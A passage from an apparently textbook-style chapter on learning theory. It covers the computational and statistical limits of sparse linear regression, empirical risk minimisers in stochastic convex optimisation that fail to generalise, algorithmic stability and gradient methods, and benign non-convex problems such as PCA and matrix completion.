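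The loss is still convex, but the hypothesis class no longer is. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one non-zero entry, while their midpoint (½, ½) has two. For any fixed subset of variables the best weights are easy to compute, so the hard part is choosing the subset. With p = 1,000 and k = 10 there are about 2.6 · 10²³ subsets, and a computer that fitted a billion of them per second would need about 8 million years to fit them all.

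### What the exact minimiser guarantees

Assume that each account's storage is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where w* has at most k non-zero entries. The prediction error of a learned ŵ is the average of (ŵ·x − w*·x)² over the training accounts. It equals the excess risk on new measurements of the same accounts. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, state the guarantee for the empirical risk minimiser: with high probability,

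prediction error ≤ c · σ² · k·ln p / m

for a constant c. For 1,000 variables, k = 10 and 1,000 accounts, this is about 7% of the noise variance, times c.

The proof uses the minimiser only at the start. Let X be the table of data with one row per account, let ξ be the list of m noise values, and write D = ŵ − w*. Because ŵ fits the sample at least as well as w*, expanding the squares gives

‖XD‖² ≤ 2·ξ·(XD).

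Dividing by ‖XD‖ shows that ‖XD‖ is at most twice the component of the noise in the direction of XD. Since D has at most 2k non-zero entries, XD lies in one of at most p^(2k) subspaces, each spanned by 2k columns of X. The projection of the noise onto any one of these subspaces has a squared length of about 2kσ², and a union bound shows that the largest squared length over all of them is at most of order σ²k·ln p. An optimisation error of ρ would add at most 2ρ to the bound.

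The guarantee depends on the subspaces only through their number and dimension, so it holds however strongly the variables are correlated. If the data include the same variable twice, the minimiser predicts just as well.

Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the sparsest weights within a given error tolerance is NP-hard. This can be proved by a short reduction from the exact cover problem, which is to decide, given 3q elements and a list of triples of them, whether some q triples contain every element exactly once. Each element becomes an account with target 1, and each triple becomes a variable that equals 1 for the accounts of its three elements and 0 for the rest. Weights with q non-zero entries give non-zero predictions on at most 3q accounts, so they can fit all 3q targets only if the q triples they use do not overlap, which makes those triples an exact cover.

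### Why a sum of absolute values favours zeros

The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, limits the sum of absolute values |w₁| + … + |w_p| to some number t, instead of limiting how many weights are non-zero. The resulting class is convex. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) shows how the two constraints are related. The smallest convex set containing all weight vectors with at most k non-zero entries, each at most M in size, consists of the vectors whose entries are at most M in size and have absolute values that add up to at most kM.

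With two weights, the constraint |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1 describes a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. Suppose the squared error is (w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ − 0.5)², with contours that are circles around the least-squares solution (2, 0.5). A circle growing from that centre first touches the diamond at the corner (1, 0), where the second weight is exactly zero. If the constraint were w₁² + w₂² ≤ 1, the allowed region would be a disc with no corners, and the circle would first touch it at about (0.97, 0.24), where both weights are non-zero.

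The best one-variable predictor is (2, 0), so the lasso chooses the right variable here but halves its weight. Learners usually solve an equivalent form of the lasso, which adds a penalty λ·(|w₁| + … + |w_p|) to the loss. A weight then stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ.

### The price of correlated variables

The argument for the exact minimiser relied on D having at most 2k non-zero entries, and the lasso's D may have many more. Its guarantee therefore needs a condition on the data. The *restricted eigenvalue* constant γ is the largest number for which

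‖Xθ‖²/m ≥ γ·‖θ‖²

holds for every vector θ that has at least a quarter of its total absolute weight in some k entries. If γ is not too small, two weight vectors that differ by such a θ cannot make nearly the same predictions unless they are close together. With a suitable penalty and suitably scaled data, Zhang and colleagues prove that running the lasso and keeping the k largest weights gives

prediction error ≤ (c/γ²) · σ² · k·ln p / m.

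This matches the exact minimiser's guarantee, up to constants, when γ is close to 1. Suppose instead that two variables, each with an average square of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. The vector θ with entries 1 and −1 for these two variables and zero elsewhere has ‖θ‖² = 2 and ‖Xθ‖²/m = 2 − 2·0.9 = 0.2, so γ is at most 0.2/2 = 0.1 and the factor 1/γ² is at least 100. If one variable duplicates another, γ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

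A weaker guarantee holds without the condition. If the absolute values of the entries of w* add up to B and the lasso uses the limit t = B, then ŵ fits at least as well as w* and the inequality ‖XD‖² ≤ 2·ξ·(XD) still holds. Its right-hand side is at most twice the largest entry of Xᵀξ, which measures how far any one variable lines up with the noise, times the sum of the absolute values in D. That sum is at most 2B, so the prediction error is at most of the order of

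σ·B·√(ln p / m).

With ten relevant variables that each have a weight of 1 (so B = 10), σ = 1 and 10,000 accounts, this bound is 0.26, ignoring constants, compared with 0.007 for the exact minimiser. Halving it takes four times as many accounts, compared with twice as many for the exact minimiser. Zhang and colleagues cite an example by Foygel and Srebro, with only two relevant variables, in which the lasso's error does shrink as slowly as 1/√m.

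### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method avoids the factor 1/γ² if it must return at most k variables. They construct a data matrix with a restricted eigenvalue constant close to any chosen γ below about 0.03. For every such method, some w* with k non-zero entries leads to an average prediction error of at least the order of (1/γ²)·σ²·k^(1−δ)·ln p / m, where δ > 0 can be arbitrarily small. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a fixed advice string for each input size. This matrix is fixed in advance, whereas an adversary chooses Natarajan's matrices after seeing the algorithm.

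The theorem covers only proper learners. The ordinary lasso is improper here because it may keep more than k variables. *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel, 2024) gives a bound for the lasso with the milder factor 1/γ.

Learners that may use somewhat more than k variables fall between these extremes. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖Xθ‖² over sparse vectors θ of length 1. Efficient methods that use on the order of k·κ variables can fit the training data as well as the best k variables do, up to any small tolerance. With k = 10 and κ = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 variables. Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) proved in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* that no efficient algorithm can reduce this number to the order of k·κ^(1−a) for any fixed a > 0. An automated Google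 system based on Gemini first found the proof.

Their theorem assumes the small-set expansion hypothesis, which states that no efficient algorithm can distinguish graphs in which some small set of vertices, of a given size, has almost all its edges inside the set from graphs in which every set of that size has almost all its edges leaving it. In the reduction, each vertex becomes a variable. The squared error increases with differences between the weights of neighbouring vertices and with each weight's distance from a certain positive value. If a set of the given size has few outgoing edges, the learner can get a good sparse fit by putting equal weights on the set and zeros elsewhere, because few edges then add to the error. If every set of that size has many outgoing edges, those edges add to the error. The result concerns empirical risk, so it does not by itself bound the prediction error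 of methods that fit the training data less closely.

The data matrices in these two theorems are worst cases. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, construct hard problems in which almost all the rows are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with correlated variables. They start from a lattice problem in which the solver receives d vectors and a point close to their sum after each has been multiplied by +1 or −1, and has to recover the signs. To turn the signs into a sparse set of weights, they divide them into k blocks and create one variable for every pattern of signs in a block. With 20 signs and four blocks, each block has 32 patterns, so there are 128 variables. Extra rows of data require the weights in each block to add up to 1, so a solution with only four non-zero weights must contain exactly one pattern per block.

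The standard efficient method for the lattice problem, Babai's rounding, tolerates less noise when the given vectors are nearly dependent, just as the lasso's guarantee weakens when variables are correlated. Gupte and colleagues show that any efficient learner that returns at most k variables, and whose error depends sufficiently less on γ than the lasso's, would also improve on Babai's rounding. The result does not cover improper learners, which may return more than k variables. It relies on lattices without special structure, which the quantum attack of November 2026 does not affect.

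Buhai and colleagues do cover improper learners, which may return weights on all p variables. Their assumption comes from a different problem, a form of sparse principal component analysis, in which the task is to decide whether Gaussian data vary equally in every direction or vary less along one hidden direction that involves only k + 1 variables. In the extreme case, the data do not vary along the hidden direction at all, so the first variable is an exact weighted sum of k others. The solver can then use a regression learner to predict the first variable from the rest. The predictions have to match the first variable closely if there is a hidden direction, and be close to zero if there is none, because the first variable is then pure noise. This simple version needs a learner that works without knowing the noise level, and a refinement removes that requirement.

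If the assumption holds, efficient learners need roughly k² examples, or p if that is smaller, to reach a small constant prediction error. Without a time limit, on the order of k·ln(p/k) examples are enough. For k = 100 and p = 100,000, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of about 700. The lasso solves these hard cases with about k²·ln p examples, so they cannot be used to prove a larger gap. But no known efficient method succeeds on every Gaussian data set with far fewer than p examples, and researchers do not know where between k² and p the limit lies.

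All these lower bounds allow the relevant variables to be the worst possible ones for the given correlations. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) instead assumes that the k relevant variables are chosen at random. For essentially any data matrix, an efficient algorithm then needs a number of examples that grows like k⁴·ln p and also depends on the accuracy, the failure probability and (very weakly) the correlations. The algorithm first changes the variables. For example, if all of them are nearly copies of one another, even a modest prediction may need weights of 1,000 and −1,000. Replacing each variable by its rescaled difference from a single reference variable makes the necessary weights small, except perhaps the weight on the reference. The lasso's slow rate then applies to the small weights. In real data, the relevant variables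 may not be a random selection, since a provider tends to measure the same underlying cause in several ways.

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review evidence that in some sparse regression problems the weight vectors with low training error form separate clusters, and a local search that starts at random usually begins in a cluster that does not contain w*. This rules out methods that only move downhill on this loss, but another loss might not have such clusters.

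### Solving the exact problem anyway

Although best subset selection is NP-hard, researchers have solved increasingly large cases of it exactly since 2015. Bertsimas and colleagues give each variable a switch zⱼ that is either 0 or 1, require |wⱼ| ≤ M·zⱼ, and allow at most k switches to be 1. A mixed-integer solver then uses *branch and bound*:

1. Let every switch take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes convex, and its minimum is a lower bound on the error of any k variables.
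2. Turn on the k most promising switches and refit, which gives a valid predictor and an upper bound on the minimum.
3. Choose one switch and create two subproblems, one with it off and one with it on.
4. Discard any subproblem whose lower bound is no better than the best predictor found so far, and repeat with the rest.

If the solver stops early, the distance between the two bounds still limits the optimisation error.

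The usual software for best subset selection could handle only about 30 variables. Bertsimas and colleagues found provably best subsets among hundreds of variables, with thousands of examples, in minutes. With 1,000 or 2,000 variables and at most 100 examples, they found near-optimal subsets in minutes but needed hours to prove how close to optimal those subsets were.

Graphics processors have since raised these limits, because they can compute bounds for many subproblems at once. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, tested such a solver on artificial data with k = 10, a correlation of 0.9 between variables and as many examples as variables. The table compares it with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, with a three-hour time limit. Where a solver ran out of time, the table gives the remaining gap between the two bounds as a percentage.

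| Variables | Linear regression: Gurobi | Linear regression: GPU solver | Logistic regression: Gurobi | Logistic regression: GPU solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 264 s | 22 s | 28% | 4,348 s |
| 4,000 | 9,717 s | 17 s | 50% | 80 s |
| 16,000 | 100% | 31 s | 33% | 101 s |

The new solver was slowest on the smallest logistic problem, where it had to process 3.8 million subproblems. This is probably because that problem also had the fewest examples, so that many subsets fitted almost equally well.

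Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, solve a version that adds a fixed penalty for each variable used instead of limiting how many are used. With 100,000 variables and 10,000 examples, their solver came within 1% of the minimum in 257 seconds on average, on a problem for which the commercial solvers ran out of memory. The time depends heavily on the number of relevant variables. With 30,000 variables and 3,000 examples, it was 19 seconds for 5 relevant variables, 102 for 10, 364 for 15 and 1,481 for 20. If the time kept quadrupling with every five more, 50 relevant variables would take about 70 days.

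Noise also slows the search. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of w*·x divided by the variance of the noise. On data of the same size, the solver took 59 seconds at a ratio of 2 and 217 seconds at a ratio of 1. At 0.5, it had not come within 1% after four hours. Both GPU solvers also add a *ridge* penalty, proportional to ‖w‖², and limit the size of each weight. A larger ridge penalty tightens the lower bounds and shortens the search, so these times do not apply to the plain subset problem.

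### Whether the exact subset predicts better

Bertsimas and colleagues found that exact subsets predicted better than the lasso in simulations with signal-to-noise ratios between about 2 and 10. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) repeated the comparison with ratios down to 0.05. Exact subsets generally predicted better at high ratios and the lasso at low ones. At a ratio of 1, the true weights explain half the variance of the target. Hastie and colleagues consider so high a share rare for noisy observational data and suggest that a fifth, or a ratio of 0.25, may be more typical. The lasso therefore tends to predict better in the noisy conditions where exact solvers are slowest.

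Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, explain the reversal with the case in which no variable matters and w* is zero. The exact minimiser then selects the subset of size k that fits the noise best, which also has the largest prediction error. With 1,000 uncorrelated variables and k = 10, ten variables chosen in advance would have an expected prediction error of 10σ²/m. The best-fitting ten have about 84σ²/m, which is still consistent with the guarantee of order σ²k·ln p / m. A lasso whose penalty is set to select the same ten variables has only about 2σ²/m, because it shrinks their weights almost to zero.

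Mazumder and colleagues therefore keep the limit of k variables and add a penalty on the size of the weights. In their experiments with weak signals, this method predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and ridge regression, and used fewer variables than the lasso. The ridge term in the GPU solvers also shrinks the weights, so it improves predictions on noisy data as well as shortening the search.

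The *relaxed lasso*, a correction that takes much less computation, did best overall in the simulations of Hastie and colleagues. It uses the lasso to choose the variables, refits them by least squares, and takes a weighted average of the lasso and least-squares weights. In the example with the diamond, it can return any point between (1, 0) and (2, 0), chosen using a validation set. It matched the lasso at low signal-to-noise ratios and exact subset selection at high ones. With 100 variables and 500 examples, computing solutions for 100 penalties and ten averages of each took less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

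## Convex problems whose minimiser does not generalise

A provider that minimises the hinge loss over weights of limited length can get close to the minimum, and uniform convergence ensures the result does nearly as well on new email. Convexity makes the minimum easier to compute, but uniform convergence holds because the hinge loss depends on the weights only through a single number, w·x. For other convex losses, an empirical risk minimiser may be easy to compute and still do badly on new data, even though a different algorithm learns well from the same examples.

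### Convex losses of a general form

*Stochastic convex optimisation* is the general version of the problem. The learner chooses a vector w of d numbers from the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1. Each example z comes independently from an unknown source and gives a loss ℓ(w, z), which is convex in w and has slope at most 1. The losses on two examples need not resemble each other.

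The analysis of one-pass stochastic gradient descent used only convexity and the limit on the slope, so it applies here too. The method's average excess risk after m examples is at most 1/√m for any d. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues asked in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009) whether minimising the empirical risk performs equally well.

### A coordinate missing from every example

Suppose the provider wants a typical profile of its accounts, meaning a vector w of d measurements that is close on average to the accounts' records. The records are incomplete, so the loss on a record is its distance from w, counting only the measurements that the record includes. This loss is convex in w and has slope at most 1.

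In the simplest case, every true value is 0 and each record lacks each measurement with probability ½, independently. Write zⱼ = 1 if the record includes measurement j and zⱼ = 0 if not. Then

ℓ(w, z) = √(z₁w₁² + … + z_d·w_d²),

which is the length of w restricted to the coordinates where z is 1. The correct profile, w = 0, has zero loss on every record and therefore zero risk.

With 10 records and 4,096 measurements, each measurement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being absent from all the records, and the chance that at least one is absent from all of them is about 98%. If one is absent, let e be the vector with a 1 in that measurement's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The loss of e is zero on every training record, so e is an empirical risk minimiser. But half of all new records include that measurement, and e has a loss of 1 on those, so its risk is ½.

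The excess-risk proof fails at the first of the identity's three brackets, the generalisation gap of e. The middle bracket is zero because e and w = 0 have the same empirical risk, and the last is zero because w = 0 has no loss on any record, so the first bracket equals the whole excess risk of ½. The proof bounds this gap by uniform convergence, which does not hold here at this sample size. More computing cannot help because the optimisation error is already zero.

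More data helps, and with 20 records the chance that at least one measurement is missing from every record falls to about 0.4%. But with infinitely many measurements, some are missing from every record no matter how many records the provider collects.

The minimiser can fail to generalise even when it is unique. In the example above, w = 0 also has zero empirical risk, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed the tie by adding a small term to every loss, 0.01 times the sum of 2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)² over all coordinates j. With infinitely many coordinates, this makes the minimiser unique. On a coordinate that no record includes, only the added term depends on wⱼ, and it is lowest at wⱼ = 1. Without the length limit, the minimiser would therefore have length at least 1, so within the unit ball it lies on the surface. Every vector of length 1 has risk at least ½, whereas w = 0 has risk 0.01. The bound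 of ½ holds because on average half of the vector's squared length is in coordinates that a new record includes, and the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least the number itself.

However, a learner that stops slightly short of the minimum may do well on this example. With ten records, the first coordinate that no record includes comes after the hundredth place about 90% of the time, and w = 0 is then within 10⁻³² of the minimum empirical risk.

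### How many examples a minimiser needs

In the coordinate example, the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of d. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that it can grow in proportion to d. His construction uses the fact that d-dimensional space contains at least 2^(d/6) directions of which any two are at least 60 degrees apart. Each example includes each direction v with probability ½, and its loss is

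ℓ(w, z) = max( ½, the largest w·v over the directions v in the example ).

At w = 0 the loss is always ½, the lowest value possible. At w = v, it is 1 if the example includes v and ½ if not. With 600 weights there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ directions, so with probability at least 63%, some direction appears in none of 100 sampled examples. That direction has loss ½ on the whole sample, so it minimises the empirical risk, but its true risk is ¾, an excess of ¼.

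Computing these losses may take exponential time, but Feldman gives a version in which each loss takes time proportional to d to compute. He also gives a version with smooth losses, and shows that adding the lasso's penalty on the weights' absolute values does not remove the problem. Without the limit on slope, a minimiser can fail with only two weights, however many examples it has, even if the losses lie between 0 and 1.

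The table shows how many examples are needed for an excess risk of at most ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| What has to hold | Examples needed | For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence over the unit ball | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Every empirical risk minimiser succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 1 million |
| Some algorithm succeeds | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

Feldman proved that uniform convergence and empirical risk minimisation both need at least this many examples. He left open whether minimisers need as many as uniform convergence, and Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that they don't. Their upper bound also holds for approximate minimisers, up to a constant factor in the accuracy.

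They explain the saving with coins. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from one with probability ½ − ε, but only about 1/ε to distinguish a probability of 2ε from one of ε. Each loss splits into its tangent at the best vector w* and a remainder. The tangent is linear in w, so about 1/ε² examples are enough to estimate its average to within ε at every w in the ball, whatever the dimension. The remainder is never negative, by convexity, and when w* lies inside the ball, the remainder's average at w equals the excess risk of w. A bad w therefore behaves like a coin with a small probability of heads, and about 1/ε examples are enough to detect it. The factor d comes from a union bound over a grid of roughly (1/ε)ᵈ vectors.

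For classification under the 0-1 loss, by contrast, no learner needs substantially fewer examples than an arbitrary ERM does in the worst case.

### Problems on which every near-minimiser fails

In Feldman's construction, w = 0 is also a minimiser, and a learner that chose it would do well. Feldman asked whether the minimiser could be both unique and bad when the dimension is only proportional to the number of examples. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) proved that it can. For any number of examples m, the paper constructs a problem with 6m weights and strongly convex losses, so the minimiser is unique. With probability at least ½, every vector whose empirical risk is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

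Burla and Livni explain why adding a random linear term to Feldman's loss, so that w = 0 is no longer a minimiser, does not work. Linear losses converge uniformly, so the average of the random terms cannot align with whichever bad direction the sample leaves open.

Their construction instead divides the weights into two parts, which they call the message and the code. The possible examples are numbered from 1 to 2m, and a sample contains at most m of them.

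1. A linear term lowers the loss when the message part points towards the numbers in the sample, so at the minimum this part records which examples occurred.
2. Another convex term adds a cost for this message. The cost falls as the code part moves towards a codeword, taken from an error-correcting code, whose bits mark the numbers that did not occur.
3. Feldman's loss, applied to the code part, is low at this codeword for every example in the sample and high for every example outside it.

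At least half of the examples that the source can produce are outside the sample, so the minimiser has a high risk.

The constants in the proof are small, so the lower bound on the minimiser's excess risk is under 0.00005 for losses with slope at most 1. The 1/√m guarantee for one-pass stochastic gradient descent falls below that only with more than 400 million examples. The theorem therefore describes how errors scale, but does not show that minimisers do much worse on a data set of ordinary size. The coordinate example, where the excess risk is ½ with only ten records, shows that minimisers can fail badly on small samples, but only with far more weights.

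Reducing the optimisation error ρ much below 1/√m brings little benefit for linear predictors, and it harms generalisation on Burla and Livni's problem. Every problem of this kind has some vector that generalises and whose empirical risk is within order 1/√m of the minimum, but on theirs no vector within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum generalises. Burla and Livni leave open whether every vector can fail to generalise at tolerances between those two.

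### Stability

An algorithm is *uniformly stable* with constant γ if replacing any one training example changes the loss of its output on any example by at most γ. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) credits this definition to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002). The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most γ. To see this, let w be its output on the sample, and let w′ be its output after a fresh example replaces the i-th. Since w′ does not depend on the original i-th example, its expected loss on that example equals the expected risk. The loss of w on the same example is one term in the empirical risk. The two losses differ by at most γ, and averaging over all i gives the result.

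The three brackets then give, on average over samples,

excess risk ≤ γ + ρ.

The last bracket is zero on average because w* does not depend on the sample. A good learner keeps both remaining terms small. An exact minimiser has ρ = 0 but may be completely unstable. In the coordinate example, replacing one record can add the missing measurement, which moves the minimiser to another coordinate and changes its loss on some records from 1 to 0. An algorithm that always returns the same vector is perfectly stable, but its ρ may be large.

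*Regularised minimisation* does this by minimising R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for some λ > 0. Suppose that replacing one example moves the minimiser from w to w′, a distance D. The old and new objectives differ in only one of the m losses, and each loss has slope at most 1. Since w′ minimises the new objective, the old objective is at most 2D/m larger at w′ than at w. The penalty makes the old objective strongly convex, so it is also at least (λ/2)D² larger at w′ than at w. Therefore D ≤ 4/(λm). Because the slopes are at most 1, the loss on any example changes by at most D, so γ ≤ 4/(λm).

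The penalty never exceeds λ/2 on the unit ball, so the regularised minimiser has an optimisation error of at most λ/2 on the original problem. Therefore

expected excess risk ≤ 4/(λm) + λ/2.

The bound is smallest when the penalty strength is λ = √(8/m), where the bound also equals √(8/m), or about 2.8/√m. With 10,000 examples the bound is about 0.028, regardless of the number of weights. The proof also applies to Burla and Livni's problem, because it doesn't use uniform convergence. In the coordinate example, the penalty makes w = 0 the only minimiser.

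A limit on the length of w does not work as well as a penalty, although the two are nearly interchangeable for linear predictors and the usual theory treats the penalty as a convenient form of the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that in the coordinate example no single limit suits every source of records. If every true value is 0, the limit has to shrink to 0 as the data grow. If the true value of the first measurement is always 1 and the rest are 0, it has to approach 1. The penalty does not have to be adjusted to the source, because the losses can outweigh it when the data support a longer vector.

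Adding the penalty does not restore uniform convergence, because the vector e still has a generalisation gap of ½, but the regularised minimiser avoids e. This does not contradict Vapnik's theorem that minimisation is "strictly" consistent only if the empirical risk converges uniformly (in one direction). Strict consistency requires the lowest empirical risk to converge to the lowest true risk even among the predictors that remain after the good ones are discarded. Regularised minimisation is not strictly consistent, but it still finds a good predictor.

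All these bounds are averages over samples, but a provider has only one sample. To guarantee the bound for strongly convex losses with probability 1 − δ, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to multiply it by 1/δ in 2009, a factor of 1,000 for 99.9% confidence. They suspected that a factor of order ln(1/δ), about 7 at that confidence, would be enough. Later work proved this up to an extra factor of log m, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed in November 2026.

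### One pass and two passes

For smooth losses, stability also explains why stochastic gradient descent works. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) restates a known bound for smooth convex losses with slope at most 1:

γ ≤ (2/m) · (the sum of all the step sizes),

provided the steps are not too large. With 10,000 examples and steps of 1/√m = 0.01, one pass has a γ of at most 0.02, and each further pass adds another 0.02.

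Without smoothness, the stability bound has an extra term of order η√T for T steps of size η. That term is already a constant after one pass with steps of 1/√m, so stability gives no useful guarantee. The guarantee of 1/√m for a single pass still holds, because its proof does not use stability. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that, on some problems, this guarantee holds even though the empirical risk after one pass is still above its minimum by a constant. The learned vector can do worse on its training examples than on new ones.

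A second pass can ruin the result. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that with the same steps of order 1/√m, the excess risk can be a constant after just one more pass. The proof uses a problem with about 500 times as many weights as examples. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T.

The best step size for T steps is therefore T^(−3/4), which gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples and a few passes, the excess risk is of order 0.1, compared with 0.01 after a single pass with larger steps. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000 passes with steps of one millionth.

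### Gradient descent

Gradient descent uses every example at every step, so it has no first pass on fresh data. For T steps of size η, it has a guarantee by Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, which Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, states as

expected excess risk ≤ c · ( 1/(ηT) + ηT/m + η√T ).

The term 1/(ηT) is part of the optimisation error, and the other two come from stability. Taking T = m² steps of size m^(−3/2) makes all three equal to 1/√m. For m = 10,000 examples, this takes 100 million full-sample steps, or a trillion gradient computations. One-pass stochastic gradient descent reaches the same order of accuracy with 10,000 gradient computations.

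The usual step size for gradient descent, 1/√T, is much larger and minimises the empirical risk much faster. Livni proved that with this step size and T at most of order m^1.5, the excess risk can be of order d/m + 1/√m (or a constant, if that is smaller). This is the rate of the worst empirical risk minimiser, so gradient descent with its usual settings has no statistical advantage over an arbitrary minimiser.

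Gradient descent with small steps can still overfit if it runs for too long. Burla and Livni proved that this can happen once ηT, the step size times the number of steps, reaches order m^1.5 for m examples, because gradient descent is then close enough to the minimum for their theorem to apply. With 10,000 examples and steps of one millionth, the guarantee is best at 100 million steps and becomes useless at about 10 billion. Overfitting is known to be possible at about a trillion steps, ignoring constants. Researchers do not know how large the excess risk can be between 10 billion and a trillion steps. Burla and Livni's lower bounds do not apply to smooth losses.

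### Guarantees that belong to the algorithm

A uniform convergence bound covers every predictor in the class, but a stability bound holds only for the output of one algorithm. In the coordinate example, e and w = 0 have the same empirical risk, but only w = 0 has low population risk. A provider that receives a weight vector from a supplier cannot use a stability bound unless it also knows how the supplier computed the vector, including the penalty, or the step size and number of steps.

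In such problems, the learner does better if it does not fully minimise the empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) proved more generally, in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, that for bounded losses, convex or not, a problem is learnable if and only if there is a stable algorithm whose empirical risk approaches the minimum as the sample grows. The minimiser itself need not be stable. For classification, learnability is equivalent to uniform convergence, but in general uniform convergence is sufficient for learnability and not necessary.

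These failures do not affect ordinary linear classifiers. If a spam filter computes a score from an email and the filter's weights, a loss such as the hinge loss is convex in the weights for spam only if the score is a concave function of them, and for legitimate email only if the score is a convex function of them. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, this is true of essentially all reasonable losses. A score that is both concave and convex is linear, apart from a constant, and uniform convergence holds for linear scores. The failures therefore affect convex problems that do not come from predicting labels, such as estimating a profile from incomplete records. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether a second pass over the data can also harm generalisation when uniform convergence holds.

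## Non-convex problems that are solved in practice

A convex problem can have a minimiser that fails on new data, and a non-convex problem can have one that is easy to compute. The oldest example of the latter is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Suppose the mail provider holds d measurements for each account, shifted so that every measurement averages zero. A predictor is a line through the origin, and its loss on an account is the squared distance from the account's measurements to the line. Let M be the d × d table whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the average, over accounts, of measurement i times measurement j. The best line runs along the vector x that minimises

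g(x) = ½ · Σ (Mᵢⱼ − xᵢxⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all i and j. This function is not convex. If M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), g is 0.5 at (1.22, 1.22) and at (−1.22, −1.22), but 5 at their midpoint.

The gradient of g is zero where Mx = ‖x‖²x. Apart from x = 0, these points are eigenvectors of M, vectors that M stretches by some factor λ without changing their direction, scaled so that ‖x‖² = λ. In the example, M stretches (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1. The second direction gives a stationary point at (0.71, −0.71), where g is 4.5. From there g curves downwards in the direction of (1, 1), with second derivative 2(1 − 3) = −4, so the point is not a local minimum. The same calculation shows that, for every M, g falls in some direction from any stationary point that does not belong to the largest λ, so every local minimum is global.

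The *power method* finds the minimiser without using g, by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by M. From (1, 0) it produces (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40), since each multiplication triples the part along (1, 1) and leaves the part along (1, −1) unchanged. The method slows down when the two largest factors are close, but then either direction is nearly optimal.

### Matrix completion

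Suppose entry Mᵢⱼ instead measures how much accounts i and j have in common, and that it depends on r hidden traits of each account. Then M = ZZᵀ, where Z has one row per account and one column per trait. The provider has measured only some pairs and wants to predict the rest. Recommender systems face the same problem, known as matrix completion. The usual approach minimises the squared error on the observed entries,

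f(X) = ½ · Σ (Mᵢⱼ − (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ)²,

over all tables X with d rows and r columns. With 100,000 accounts and ten traits, X contains a million numbers. The standard convex method works on the completed matrix, which has ten billion entries.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, proved that every local minimum recovers M exactly, provided that

- the provider observes each entry independently with the same probability, which can be as low as order 1/d, times a polynomial in r, log d and the two quantities that follow;
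- no row of Z is much longer than the average row;
- the traits have comparable strength;
- f includes a penalty on very long rows of X.

Stochastic gradient descent then finds the matrix M in polynomial time from any starting point. The condition on rows is necessary because without it M could have a single non-zero entry, and a provider that observes 1% of the entries would have a 99% chance of seeing only zeros.

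The proof is short for one trait, when M = zzᵀ for a vector z of length 1. If the provider observes every entry, a zero gradient at x implies (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴. At a local minimum the function cannot curve downwards in the direction z, which gives ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1 and therefore ‖x‖² ≥ ⅓. A zero gradient also implies (x·z)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. Since x·z is not zero, x has length 1, so x is z or −z. Each step uses a sum over the entries of the matrix. When the provider observes a random sample of entries, the sum over the sample is close to a fixed fraction of the full sum, so the same steps hold with small errors.

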